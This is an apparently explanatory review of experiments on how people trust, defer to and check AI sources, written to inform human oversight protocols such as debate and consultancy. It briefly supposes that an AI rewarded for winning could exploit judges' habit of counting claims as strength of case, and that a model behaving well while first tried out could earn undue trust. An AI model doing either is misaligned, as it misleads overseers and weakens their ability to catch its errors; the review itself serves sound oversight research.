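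On average, participants trusted the AI and the human fact-checkers about equally. Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* reports that people assumed the AI was objective and accurate but also distrusted it for lacking human judgement, and that the two views offset each other. Trust depended on how strongly the display brought each view to mind. With about 145 people per type of fact-checker, the experiment would miss a true difference of a quarter of a standard deviation roughly four times in ten, so it can't establish that trust was exactly equal.

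The negative view was more likely to arise when the fact-checker cited evidence, even though people understood that approach better than the approach based on wording. Mengqi Liao and Sundar attribute this to a belief that AI is good at spotting telltale signs in a text and humans are better at piecing evidence together. If judges in an oversight protocol share that belief, they may readily accept an AI critic's complaint about a miscopied figure but resist its assessment of conflicting evidence. Debaters and consultants mostly piece evidence together, so the positive heuristic could be weaker for them than the general studies suggest.

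However, people can distrust AI and still believe it is objective. In *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?*, an experiment on political news, people trusted human journalists more than AI journalists but perceived the AI journalists as less biased. A judge might sincerely say she doesn't trust AI, yet fail to look for a slant in its arguments because she distrusts only its skill. Asking judges whether they trust AI would therefore not identify those who, like her, believe it is objective.

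### When the average is zero

Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, showed 233 people a short tweet, either accurate or inaccurate, on the profile of a human journalist or an AI news bot. Participants rated the source's credibility, objectivity, bias and accuracy. In the full sample, the ratings again did not differ significantly between the human and AI profiles.

The label may have had no effect on anyone, or it may have moved people's ratings in opposite directions. Suppose 100 people would each rate a tweet 4 out of 7 if a human journalist posted it. If they are told a bot posted it instead, the 50 who think machines are objective rate it 5, and the 50 who think machines are crude rate it 3. The average is still 4, even though the label affected everyone's rating.

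The spread of the ratings would not necessarily give the two groups away either. If ratings normally have a standard deviation of 1.3, and the label pushes half the people up by half a point and half of them down by the same amount, the standard deviation rises only to

√(1.3² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.39.

With around 115 people per label, an experimenter would usually miss such a small increase. The better method is to measure each person's belief and test whether the effect of the label depends on that belief.

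Wischnewski and Krämer did this with a short article about gender-neutral language in Germany, which they attributed either to a human journalist or to a news algorithm. Among the 394 participants who had an opinion on the subject, trust in the article differed between the two labels by only 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, well within chance. When the researchers took people's scores on the four statements about machines into account, their regression implied roughly

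human advantage = 0.95 − 0.22b,

where b is a person's belief score. Someone with a score of 2 would trust the human's article more by 0.51 points. Someone with a score of 6 would trust the algorithm's article more by 0.37 points. The advantage changes sign at about 4.3, not far from the average score of 3.79, which is why it almost disappeared in the overall comparison. (The paper treats the 0.95 as a sign that people trusted the human author more. On this reading it is the predicted gap for a person with a belief score of 0, on a scale that starts at 1.)

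Jung and colleagues also found that the label mattered only among people who strongly endorsed the heuristic. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so the finding is weaker evidence than the German result, which tested a hypothesis registered beforehand.

Opposite views can cancel out within one person or across a group, and Liao and colleagues' explanation allows for both. The difference matters for oversight. A judge who thinks an AI is impartial but clumsy may trust it about as much as she should. A group in which half trust it too much and half too little has the same average level of trust, but in most protocols one member decides each case alone, and that member trusts the AI either too much or too little.

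### Believing it and acting on it

In the news-bot experiment, people who endorsed the heuristic rated the source as more credible, more objective, more accurate and less biased. The analysis included all participants, about half of whom had seen a human journalist's profile, so this result doesn't show that the belief makes people trust AI. Jung and colleagues conclude that the heuristic still shapes what people think of a source, but that its effect depends less and less on whether the source is a human or a machine.

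A more mundane explanation is that questionnaires about machines may partly measure a general readiness to trust, or a habit of choosing the agreeable end of every scale. Either would raise the ratings of humans and bots alike. This explanation fits the booking experiment less well, because the belief made no difference there when the agent was human. The two experiments used different tasks and were seven years apart, so they do not show whether people changed or the questions measured different things.

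Some other trait could also produce both the belief and the trust. One candidate is distrust of other people, which tends to go with a better opinion of machines. In a related experiment with 506 participants, Lan and colleagues found that among people inclined to believe in conspiracies, an AI fact-checker could strengthen positive views of machines, and with them the intention to correct misinformation. If a judge accepts an AI's argument because she suspects a human adviser would have an agenda, telling her more about machines may change little.

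Measuring people's views of machines after the main task can also be a problem. Wischnewski and Krämer did so after participants had read the article. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived*, did so after participants had debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Among participants who knew it was an AI, those with stronger machine heuristics found it more neutral (a correlation of 0.51) and gave up more of their belief in the conspiracy (0.33). From these correlations, one would expect people to rate a

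 partner they knew was an AI as more neutral than one they thought was human. Yet participants who thought they were talking to a human rated their partner about half a standard deviation more neutral than those who knew it was an AI did. Ballot and colleagues acknowledge that the conversation may have shaped participants' opinions of machines, rather than the reverse.

To show that the belief makes people scrutinise AI less, researchers would have to change it in a randomly chosen half of their participants. They could, for instance, show those participants an AI that gets its facts right but selects them to favour one side, then confirm that they think AI less neutral but no less capable. They could then give everyone the same AI arguments, containing the same planted errors, and count how many claims each person checks and how many errors they accept.

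## Experiments that change what people are told about an AI arguer

Several research teams have changed what people believe about an AI before it argues with them. Some told one group that a message came from a machine and another group that the same message came from a person. Others warned participants that the AI was slanted. The teams assigned participants to groups at random, so differences between the groups can't come from some people being more trusting to begin with. Most of the Penn State results can't rule out that explanation. Nearly all these experiments measure how far people moved towards the AI's position, but most don't measure whether people checked its arguments before accepting them.

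### The same message from a machine or a person

Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, report four studies with about 2,100 people. Each participant read a message that opposed her own view on a contested issue. The wording stayed the same, and only the stated source varied. In the first two studies the topic was universal healthcare. The researchers compared ChatGPT with another study participant in the first and with an expert on the subject in the second. The average ratings were:

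| Rating of the source | ChatGPT (study 1) | Another participant | ChatGPT (study 2) | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 4.14 | 4.64 | 4.21 | 5.06 |
| Informative | 6.16 | 5.30 | 6.35 | 5.82 |
| Intent on persuading | 5.17 | 5.59 | 5.26 | 6.54 |

Some of these differences are small. With two groups of equal size, the gap in standard deviations is roughly

d ≈ 2t/√N,

where t is the test statistic and N the number of people. For persuasive intent in the first study, a p-value of .02 with 457 people means a t of about 2.3 and a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations.

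Calling the human an expert seems to have made her look more biased and more eager to persuade. The comparison is rough because the two studies had different participants, but the result is plausible, since someone who has studied healthcare for years probably has a position on it. Participants also rated ChatGPT as more informative than the expert, even though the words were identical. The label therefore changed how competent the source seemed, as well as how neutral.

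In the third study, Lu and colleagues credited a message about vaccination to either Bard, then the name of Google's chatbot, or a social media influencer. People were more receptive to the opposing position when they thought Bard had written the message. To find out why, the researchers ran a mediation analysis. It estimates how far the label shifts a perception such as bias (a), and how far receptiveness varies with that perception among people who saw the same label (b). The product a × b is the part of the label's effect that appears to run through the perception. The researchers included bias, informativeness and persuasive intent in the same analysis, and attribute the extra receptiveness to all three.

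Random assignment supports a causal reading of a, the effect of the source label on perceived bias, but not of b, the link between perceived bias and judgments of the message. People who found the message reasonable for other reasons might then have called its source unbiased. The choice of human source also matters. The fourth study, on gun control, compared another Google model, PaLM 2, with an advocacy group. Influencers and advocacy groups are often paid to promote a view, so an AI can look neutral beside them even without a reputation for objectivity.

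Participants who thought Bard had written the message were more willing to look for further information. This receptiveness isn't the same as under-scrutiny, since a judge should be open to arguments she dislikes. In Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Tormala describes this openness as the start of a "cascading set of outcomes" that includes seeing the other side as a bit more reasonable. Participants didn't have to find mistakes in the message, so the studies don't show whether the AI label would have made mistakes easier to miss.

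### A warning that the AI is on the other side

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) comes closest to testing the belief directly. Its 2,144 American participants each held at least one economic misconception, such as the idea that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to argue for the consensus among academic economists and not to invent evidence.

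Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank screen. Another quarter read a general caution that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to balance them. The third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The last group read much the same warning, plus details of political donations and remarks by Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes ChatGPT. They also saw a photograph of him with either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, whichever they were more likely to object to.

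Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who had seen no warning. It fell by 0.93 points after the warning about training data and by 0.86 after the stronger version with Altman. The stronger warning therefore cut persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), so most of the AI's influence remained. Among people who had held their misconception strongly, 34.4% of those who saw no warning gave it up completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the stronger warning.

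The general caution had almost no effect. In their preprint, DiGiuseppe and Robison estimate the effect at 0.026 points with a standard error of 0.089, so even at the top of the confidence interval it would have reduced the AI's influence by only about a sixth. One possible reason is that "may be biased" doesn't tell listeners which claims to doubt, whereas a warning that names the direction of the bias does.

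The transcripts give some idea of what the stronger warning changed. A language model compared pairs of conversations and picked the one in which the participant argued more and, in a separate task, the one in which they were more dismissive. After the stronger warning, people wrote more and argued more, but there was little sign that they dismissed the AI or gave up on the conversation. This is some of the best evidence that doubts about an AI's neutrality make people work harder against its arguments, although people can raise objections without checking any facts.

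DiGiuseppe and Robison think people were defending their political side. In a further analysis that fits this reading, the warnings reduced persuasion whether or not the misconception matched the participant's party line. For example, a Republican who believes in rent control might read that ChatGPT leans left and then see it argue against rent control. A careful judge would give that argument extra weight, because a left-leaning source has no obvious motive to make it. People seem instead to have resisted the source without considering which of its claims the supposed slant would favor.

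Their resistance also made them less accurate, at least by the economists' standard, because ChatGPT was correcting errors. The same resistance would have looked like good judgment if ChatGPT had been spreading errors. But ChatGPT always argued for the consensus, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would have helped in that case.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two more experiments, with 1,223 people in total, that did use a misleading AI-generated article. The article affected people's reasoning whether the researchers credited it to a human or to an AI. Warning people beforehand lowered their trust in AI-generated information but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence. Distrust therefore gave people no clear protection from a bad argument, although in the earlier case it had kept them from benefiting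 from a sound one.

A judge's position also differs from that of DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants, who heard that the AI was biased against their own party. That is a claim about hostility as well as neutrality. Someone judging questions about a science-fiction story has no party to defend, so she might argue back less than they did or weigh the same warning more calmly.

### Labels that made no difference, or helped the human

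If people generally credited machines with neutrality, calling an arguer an AI should make it more persuasive. In several experiments it didn't.

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some people saw a label saying that an "expert AI model" wrote the message, some saw a label crediting a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinion by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Those labeled as AI-written moved it 1.04 points less than those labeled as human-written, with a confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. Any advantage the AI gained over the human expert by seeming neutral was therefore probably less than a point. The labels also didn't affect how accurate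 people thought the message was.

Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies that few people feel strongly about, whereas Lu and colleagues chose polarizing ones. This may explain part of the difference, because readers who don't expect a human to have an agenda have no reason to prefer a machine that supposedly lacks one. The Gallegos data also date from 2024, and older people in that sample responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

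The next experiment, in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), tested the labels in conversation. Its 955 participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed or, failing that, some other belief that most experts reject. GPT-4o argued against it for two rounds. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5, with no significant difference between the labels.

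The researchers report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 to 1 in favor of a model that ignores the label and the AI's conversational style, meaning that this model predicts the data about 518,000 times better than one that includes them. That figure comes from dropping six terms at once. Spread evenly, it is about 9 to 1 per term, which is still decent evidence but much weaker. The manipulation was also imperfect, since 45% of the "expert" group later described their partner in clearly human terms, while 21% suspected an AI. The null result held when the researchers excluded people who had spotted the AI.

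A more basic difficulty is that "expert" suggests knowledge while "AI" may suggest neutrality. Suppose people think the AI knows the right answer 80% of the time (k) and argues honestly 95% of the time (h), and think the reverse about the expert. The earlier formula for reliability, r = kh + (1 − k)(1 − h), gives

AI: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77

expert: 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77.

The AI and expert labels would be equally persuasive even though people believed quite different things about the two sources. Finding no difference between the labels therefore doesn't show that perceived neutrality is irrelevant.

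To separate the two, an experiment also needs a human with no special knowledge. *Artificial Influence?* (Goel, Bergeron and colleagues, 2025) included one. The researchers recruited 1,690 Americans who held a false or unsupported belief, and those who received the treatment talked to ChatGPT for up to five rounds. The researchers told each of them that their partner was ChatGPT, an expert, or a fellow respondent who disagreed with them. Certainty fell under all three labels, and 29% of participants switched to the accurate view. The expert label worked better than the fellow-respondent label, but the ChatGPT label did not work significantly better.

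People who thought AI was more objective were no more open to ChatGPT's arguments than others were, which doesn't fit well with the machine heuristic. The researchers wrote in Tech Policy Press that ChatGPT's persuasiveness didn't seem to depend on any special credibility as a source. The conversations did not reduce certainty about two Republican-leaning beliefs, on the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines.

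The human label's largest advantage also comes from a study about vaccines. Ballot and colleagues, whose participants rated a supposed human as more neutral than a known AI, recruited people with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. After the debate, confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7 points among those who knew they were talking to an AI, and by nearly 13 among those who thought they were talking to a person. Expertise can't easily explain the gap, since the supposed humans were described as a communication student, a journalist and a social worker in training.

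Ballot and colleagues estimate that perceived neutrality accounted for 3.86 of the 5.88-point difference between the labels, or about two thirds. Their mediation analysis is open to the same doubt as Lu and colleagues'. They also removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left the human-label group more credulous.

Taken at face value, though, both analyses found that people conceded more to whichever source they thought was neutral, but they differ on which source that was. Lu and colleagues asked about systems from 2023, and each participant read a single message. Ballot and colleagues had participants argue with a chatbot for three rounds about something that mattered to them, and they suspect that people have grown warier of AI. Zoizner and colleagues (2025) similarly found that people rated political news credited to AI as negatively as news from outlets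 on the opposing side. So an oversight team can't assume that its judges will see an AI as the neutral party.

Telling people what an AI is trying to do may matter less than telling them whose side it is on. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Just the facts* (2025), an experiment with 1,297 people, GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when the researchers told participants that it aimed to change their minds. A judge in a consultancy already knows that the consultant is arguing for an answer, and this result suggests that reminding her may do little.

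### How much comes from sheer information

Boissin and colleagues conclude that AI persuades people through the facts it produces, whoever they think is producing them. Large studies of political persuasion support this. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the views of 76,977 people in Britain. Of eight strategies, telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when the model was simply told to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

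The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. Prompts and training methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching in the meantime.

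Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. These figures are based on group averages, and individual conversations vary far more. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasion between AI and humans, which suggests that the AI gained little or no advantage from being a machine.

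People also rated the slowed-down AI as more human-like. If part of the AI's advantage came from seeming like a machine, slowing it down would have removed that part too. But people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by more than its human-likeness rating rose. The number of claims also predicted which humans were more persuasive, and the machine heuristic can't explain that.

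For a judge, the volume of claims is a problem in its own right. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false claim is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46% with 12 claims

1 − 0.95³⁷ ≈ 85% with 37 claims.

A judge may be right that each claim in an argument is very probably true, even though the argument very probably contains at least one false claim. She could check every claim, but checking 37 takes far more work than checking 12. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may instead take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. That shortcut favors the AI whatever the judge believes about machines, and an AI rewarded for winning could learn to exploit it.

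These findings are consistent with the bias-warning experiment. The persuasion studies explain most of what makes an AI convincing, and DiGiuseppe and Robison found that changing only what people read beforehand reduced its persuasive effect by about a quarter. They also prompted ChatGPT to keep its replies short. Reputation might matter less when a source presents many facts, but no known experiment has varied both reputation and the number of facts.

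### An openly partisan assistant

Most of these experiments measure opinions. Lai, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to a judge's job in *Biased AI improves human decision-making but reduces trust*. In randomized trials, 2,500 participants evaluated information with the help of versions of GPT-4o that had different political leanings. Participants with a partisan assistant engaged more, performed better and showed less bias in their evaluations than those with a neutral one. The benefit was greater when the assistant's politics opposed their own.

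Participants nevertheless trusted the partisan assistants too little and the neutral ones too much, given how much each helped. This is close to what the under-scrutiny argument predicts. But the assistants differed in what they wrote as well as in how neutral they seemed, and a provocative claim may make a reader think harder even if she has no opinion about the AI that wrote it.

Giving participants two assistants, one leaning to each side of their own view, closed the gap between how well they thought the AI had helped them and how well it actually had. This setup resembles a debate, in which the judge can see that at least one of the two debaters is arguing for a particular side.

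### Judges who are paid to be right

DiGiuseppe and Robison paid participants about $12 to $13 an hour regardless of what they ended up believing about rent control, so participants could defend a cherished opinion without losing money. A judge who earns a bonus for correct verdicts has a reason to check the AI's claims and to change her mind when they turn out to be right, so she may react to a warning more usefully than these participants did.

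A bonus for accuracy is less likely to make a judge check if she thinks the AI is unlikely to be wrong. Under the earlier rule, she checks when q × L > c, where q is her estimate of the chance of error, L is what she would lose from an error and c is the cost of checking. If c is 1 and she puts the chance of error at 25%, she checks when she would lose more than 4 from an error. If believing the AI is neutral lowers her estimate to 5%, she checks only when she would lose more than 20, so the bonus would have to be five times as large to produce the same checking.

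Whether a warning improves her verdicts depends on which arguments it makes her reject. If the AI argues for the right answer a share p of the time, and she accepts a share R of its right arguments and W of its wrong ones, then

accuracy = pR + (1 − p)(1 − W).

Suppose that without a warning a judge accepts 80% of right arguments and 60% of wrong ones. In a consultancy where the AI is right half the time, her accuracy is 60%. Suppose a warning makes her accept 28% fewer of both, a figure borrowed from DiGiuseppe and Robison for illustration. She then accepts 57.6% of right arguments and 43.2% of wrong ones, and her accuracy falls to about 57%. If the warning reduced only her acceptance of wrong arguments, her accuracy would rise to about 68%.

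Indiscriminate suspicion does more harm when the AI is more reliable. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same judge's accuracy would fall from 76% to about 58%. The political experiments suggest that this is a real danger, since people in them resisted correct arguments and didn't seem to consider which arguments the alleged bias would affect. But those people already favored one side. No known experiment has given paid judges the same warning about an AI that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and then reported R and W separately.

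## Automation bias in cockpits and clinics

Researchers in aviation and medicine have come closer to such an experiment. They give people a machine that is usually right, plant some errors in its output, and count how many go uncaught. The participants perform a task rather than defend an opinion. The researchers count two forms of automation bias separately. An omission error is missing something the machine didn't flag, and a commission error is following its advice unchecked or against the evidence. These experiments test the links from less checking to wrong verdicts, but not the first link, from belief in the machine's neutrality to less checking, because the researchers did not set out to measure that belief.

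### Wrong prompts in a flight simulator

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known of these experiments in 1999, and Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and some gauges, and press the correct button whenever the plane passed a marked point or a gauge went into the red. There were 100 such events in all. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong, but said that the gauges and map were always right.

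The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction six times. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also obeyed 65% of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them obeyed all six, although a glance at another part of the screen would have shown that each was wrong.

On average, they underestimated the aid, guessing that it was about 82% reliable when the true figure was 94%. Trained pilots showed a similar gap between opinion and behavior. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Asking judges how much they trust an AI may therefore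 reveal little about what they will do with its verdicts.

Students made more errors if they thought the aid made them more accurate, or if they thought it let them hand over responsibility for the monitoring. The correlations were 0.44 for omission errors and around 0.6 for commission errors. Neither belief is about neutrality. The students also answered after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had done.

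Students who obeyed a wrong instruction may have checked the gauge and sided with the aid anyway, or may never have checked. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with a written exercise that showed 70 students both sources. They imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. They made 18 choices, and for each one they were told how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Students mostly sided with whichever source was more reliable. A similar exercise about a car gave an average of −0.01.

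Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check, not because they see contrary evidence and discount it. That fits the checking rule from earlier, since the exercise made checking almost effortless. It is weaker evidence about the objectivity belief, because a gauge is also a machine, and someone who thinks machines are neutral has no reason to prefer the computer to it. The average also hid two groups, one leaning towards the computer and the other towards the gauges.

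Adding a second person didn't help. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students flew alone and 48 pairs flew together, with both members of each pair responsible for monitoring. The pairs made about as many errors of each kind as the students flying alone. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to do, which may have distracted them, but busy reviewers in an oversight protocol would have other work too.

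### Doctors with planted errors

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a comparable test with a language model in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. As they report in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the suggestions for three cases.

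*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of them. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The altered suggestion was ALS, and it cited a muscle test that the physicians had never received, much as the debater cited an invented quotation.

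Physicians given sound suggestions scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases for the group with sound suggestions and 76.1% for the group with flawed ones. If the reasoning scores cover all six cases, and the flawed-suggestion group did as well as the other group on its three unaltered cases, it would have averaged about 62% on the other three.

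Misplaced trust may not explain all of that loss. A physician who ignored every bad suggestion would still have missed the help that the other group received, and the trial had no group without AI for comparison. Every group also took the course, so, as Bihorac points out, the trial can show only that trained physicians were still vulnerable, not how much the training helped.

A 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, which Bihorac also describes, did have an unaided baseline. When 457 American clinicians evaluated cases of acute respiratory failure, seeing predictions from a systematically biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from that baseline. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to restore their accuracy.

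Experience gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The share they rated correctly was:

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
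| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the system would seem credible. Laplace's standard rule of thumb puts the chance of another success at (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n trials, which is 11/12, or 92%, after ten out of ten. The system was right on only 28 of the next 40 mammograms, or 70%. Some of the deference was therefore a fair inference from an unrepresentative start, and a model that behaves well while people are first trying it out could earn the same confidence.

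Experienced doctors did better in a study by Orson Xu and colleagues, published in August 2026. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning in plain language. For laypeople, the explanations raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care physicians held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than physicians. But physicians also deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

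Doctors at work may be less suggestible than doctors in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in real clinics, compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by those who didn't. A statistical classifier could barely tell them apart, so the physicians don't seem to have adopted the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly reached the same conclusions the doctors would have reached without it, and the comparison can't show how they would have responded to a wrong assessment.

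### Tired, busy or convinced

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey traced both kinds of error largely to attention. People with several tasks spend less time watching the one that a machine seems to be handling, and this is true of both experts and beginners. The flight-simulator students' errors fit that explanation, because the joystick needed their attention throughout.

Other findings don't fit it so well. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies and found automation bias among people with only one task, typically a diagnosis where the machine's answer was hard to verify. Lyell and Coiera suggest that the bias depends on the mental effort the decision itself demands. Their evidence is patchy, since only six of the studies came from health care and few reported a significance test against a control condition. In *Automation bias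 in electronic prescribing*, participants missed prescribing errors that the software failed to flag and acted on incorrect alerts, but neither interruptions nor more complex tasks affected how often they did so.

Difficulty of checking can't be the whole explanation either, because the students could easily have looked at a gauge. Still, reduced checking does seem to be part of why the errors go uncaught. In simulated prescribing tasks, fewer people opened the relevant drug references when they had a faulty decision aid than when they had none. People who spent a smaller share of their time on the references made more errors.

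Skitka gave Aviation Today several more causes. People take mental shortcuts, they work less hard when they share a task, even with a computer, and they defer to computers as authorities that seem smarter than people. A pilot who hasn't been following the instruments closely may also doubt herself and assume that the computer has noticed something she missed.

Doctors may also have practical reasons to follow an AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who overrule an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor worried about this might follow advice she thinks is wrong. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to terms like "over-reliance" because such terms can hide the variety of causes and lead organizations to the wrong remedy. Training, a popular remedy, won't address every cause.

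All these causes could affect a judge who has never wondered whether machines are neutral. Changing the conditions one at a time would help separate them. If she catches more errors once she has no other tasks, attention was at least part of the problem. If she catches more only after learning that the AI is arguing for one side, her belief in its neutrality is a more likely cause.

### When deferring is the sensible choice

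Deferring to an aid is sometimes correct. Suppose an aid is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a person working alone is right on 70. If she always defers, she scores 90 and catches none of the aid's 10 errors. If she always follows her own judgment, and her mistakes are unrelated to the aid's, she catches 7 of those errors but wrongly overrules the aid on 27 of the other 90 cases, and scores 70. The aid is right on 27 of the 34 cases where they disagree, so she should always defer unless she can tell which 27 those are.

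A doctor who wants the best result for her patients could reasonably adopt that policy even with an accurate view of the aid, but an overseer could not, because her job is to catch the aid's errors.

Asking her for a verdict is part of the problem. If she instead reported each disagreement with the aid, the 34 disputed cases would include 7 of its 10 errors. If someone else then settled every disputed case correctly, only the 3 cases that she and the aid both got wrong would remain as errors, and accuracy would reach 97%. She would have to form her own opinion before seeing the aid's answer, though, since Xu's physicians deferred more when the AI's answer came first.

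The flight-simulator results show how people can score well overall while overseeing an automated aid poorly. Students with the aid handled 88.7 of the 100 events correctly on average, compared with 83.7 for students without it. But someone who always obeyed the aid would have scored 88. The students caught about 5.6 of the aid's 12 failures, but lost nearly all of that gain through about five mistakes on events where the aid was right.

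### When people ignore the machine

People also under-use machine advice, and not only because they lose patience with algorithms that make mistakes. In a 2025 meta-analysis of 163 studies, Qin and colleagues found that people tend to prefer AI to a human when they think both that the AI is more capable at the task and that the task doesn't call for attention to someone's individual circumstances. Otherwise, they tend to prefer the human. For most people, detecting fraud meets both conditions, but therapy doesn't.

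Questions in an oversight protocol usually concern facts, code or the record of an attack rather than anyone's personal circumstances. The judge also knows that the AI may be more capable than she is, since that is why the protocol exists. If the pattern carries over to oversight, aversion will offer little protection against an AI's errors. However, the studies measured whom people preferred, and a judge who prefers an AI might still check its work.

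People can also learn to ignore a machine after repeated false alarms. *Deciding with the machine*, a commentary on nursing, describes a hypothetical nurse who gets her third sepsis alert of the night for a patient who seems stable. After weeks of false positives, she dismisses it by reflex. That may be a mistake even if she is right to distrust the alerts. If one alert in 50 is genuine, and missing a genuine one is 100 times as bad as having to check an alert, then ignoring an alert is, on average, twice as bad as checking it. A reviewer whose AI critic flags everything is in a similar position.

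A person can also underrate a machine and still follow it too often, as the students in the simulator did. Raising or lowering judges' general opinion of AI is therefore an unreliable way to change how closely they check it.

### From alarms to arguments

Red-team adjudication most resembles the cockpit. The AI gives a verdict with little argument, and the record of the attack takes the place of the gauges. A reviewer who approves a wrong verdict without opening the record makes a commission error. In critique-assisted review, a reviewer could make omission errors by no longer looking for flaws that the critic didn't mention. The mechanisms behind these errors probably carry over better than the error rates. Students who were busy with a joystick and had seconds to respond might miss far more than a reviewer who has an afternoon, although the reviewer's material would also be much harder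 to check.

Unlike an alarm, an argument gives the judge reasons to examine, but those reasons don't automatically help her. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily making them better at telling good advice from bad. Xu interprets this to mean that an expert can test an explanation against what she already knows, while a novice takes the explanation as part of the evidence.

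A judge in an oversight protocol is often closer to the novice. Suppose explanations affected her as they did Xu's laypeople, raising her accuracy by 13% when the AI was right and lowering it by 21% when it was wrong, measured from the same baseline. In a consultancy where the AI is right half the time, explanations would lower her accuracy by about 4% overall. They would help only if the AI were right more than about 62% of the time.

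Debate has an advantage over the cockpit and the clinic because an opponent can show the judge contrary evidence. Skitka's written exercise did much the same by presenting the gauges and the computer side by side, and the bias disappeared. But the exercise also told students how reliable each source was, which a debate judge has to work out herself. She also still has to look for contrary evidence on any point the opponent doesn't raise.

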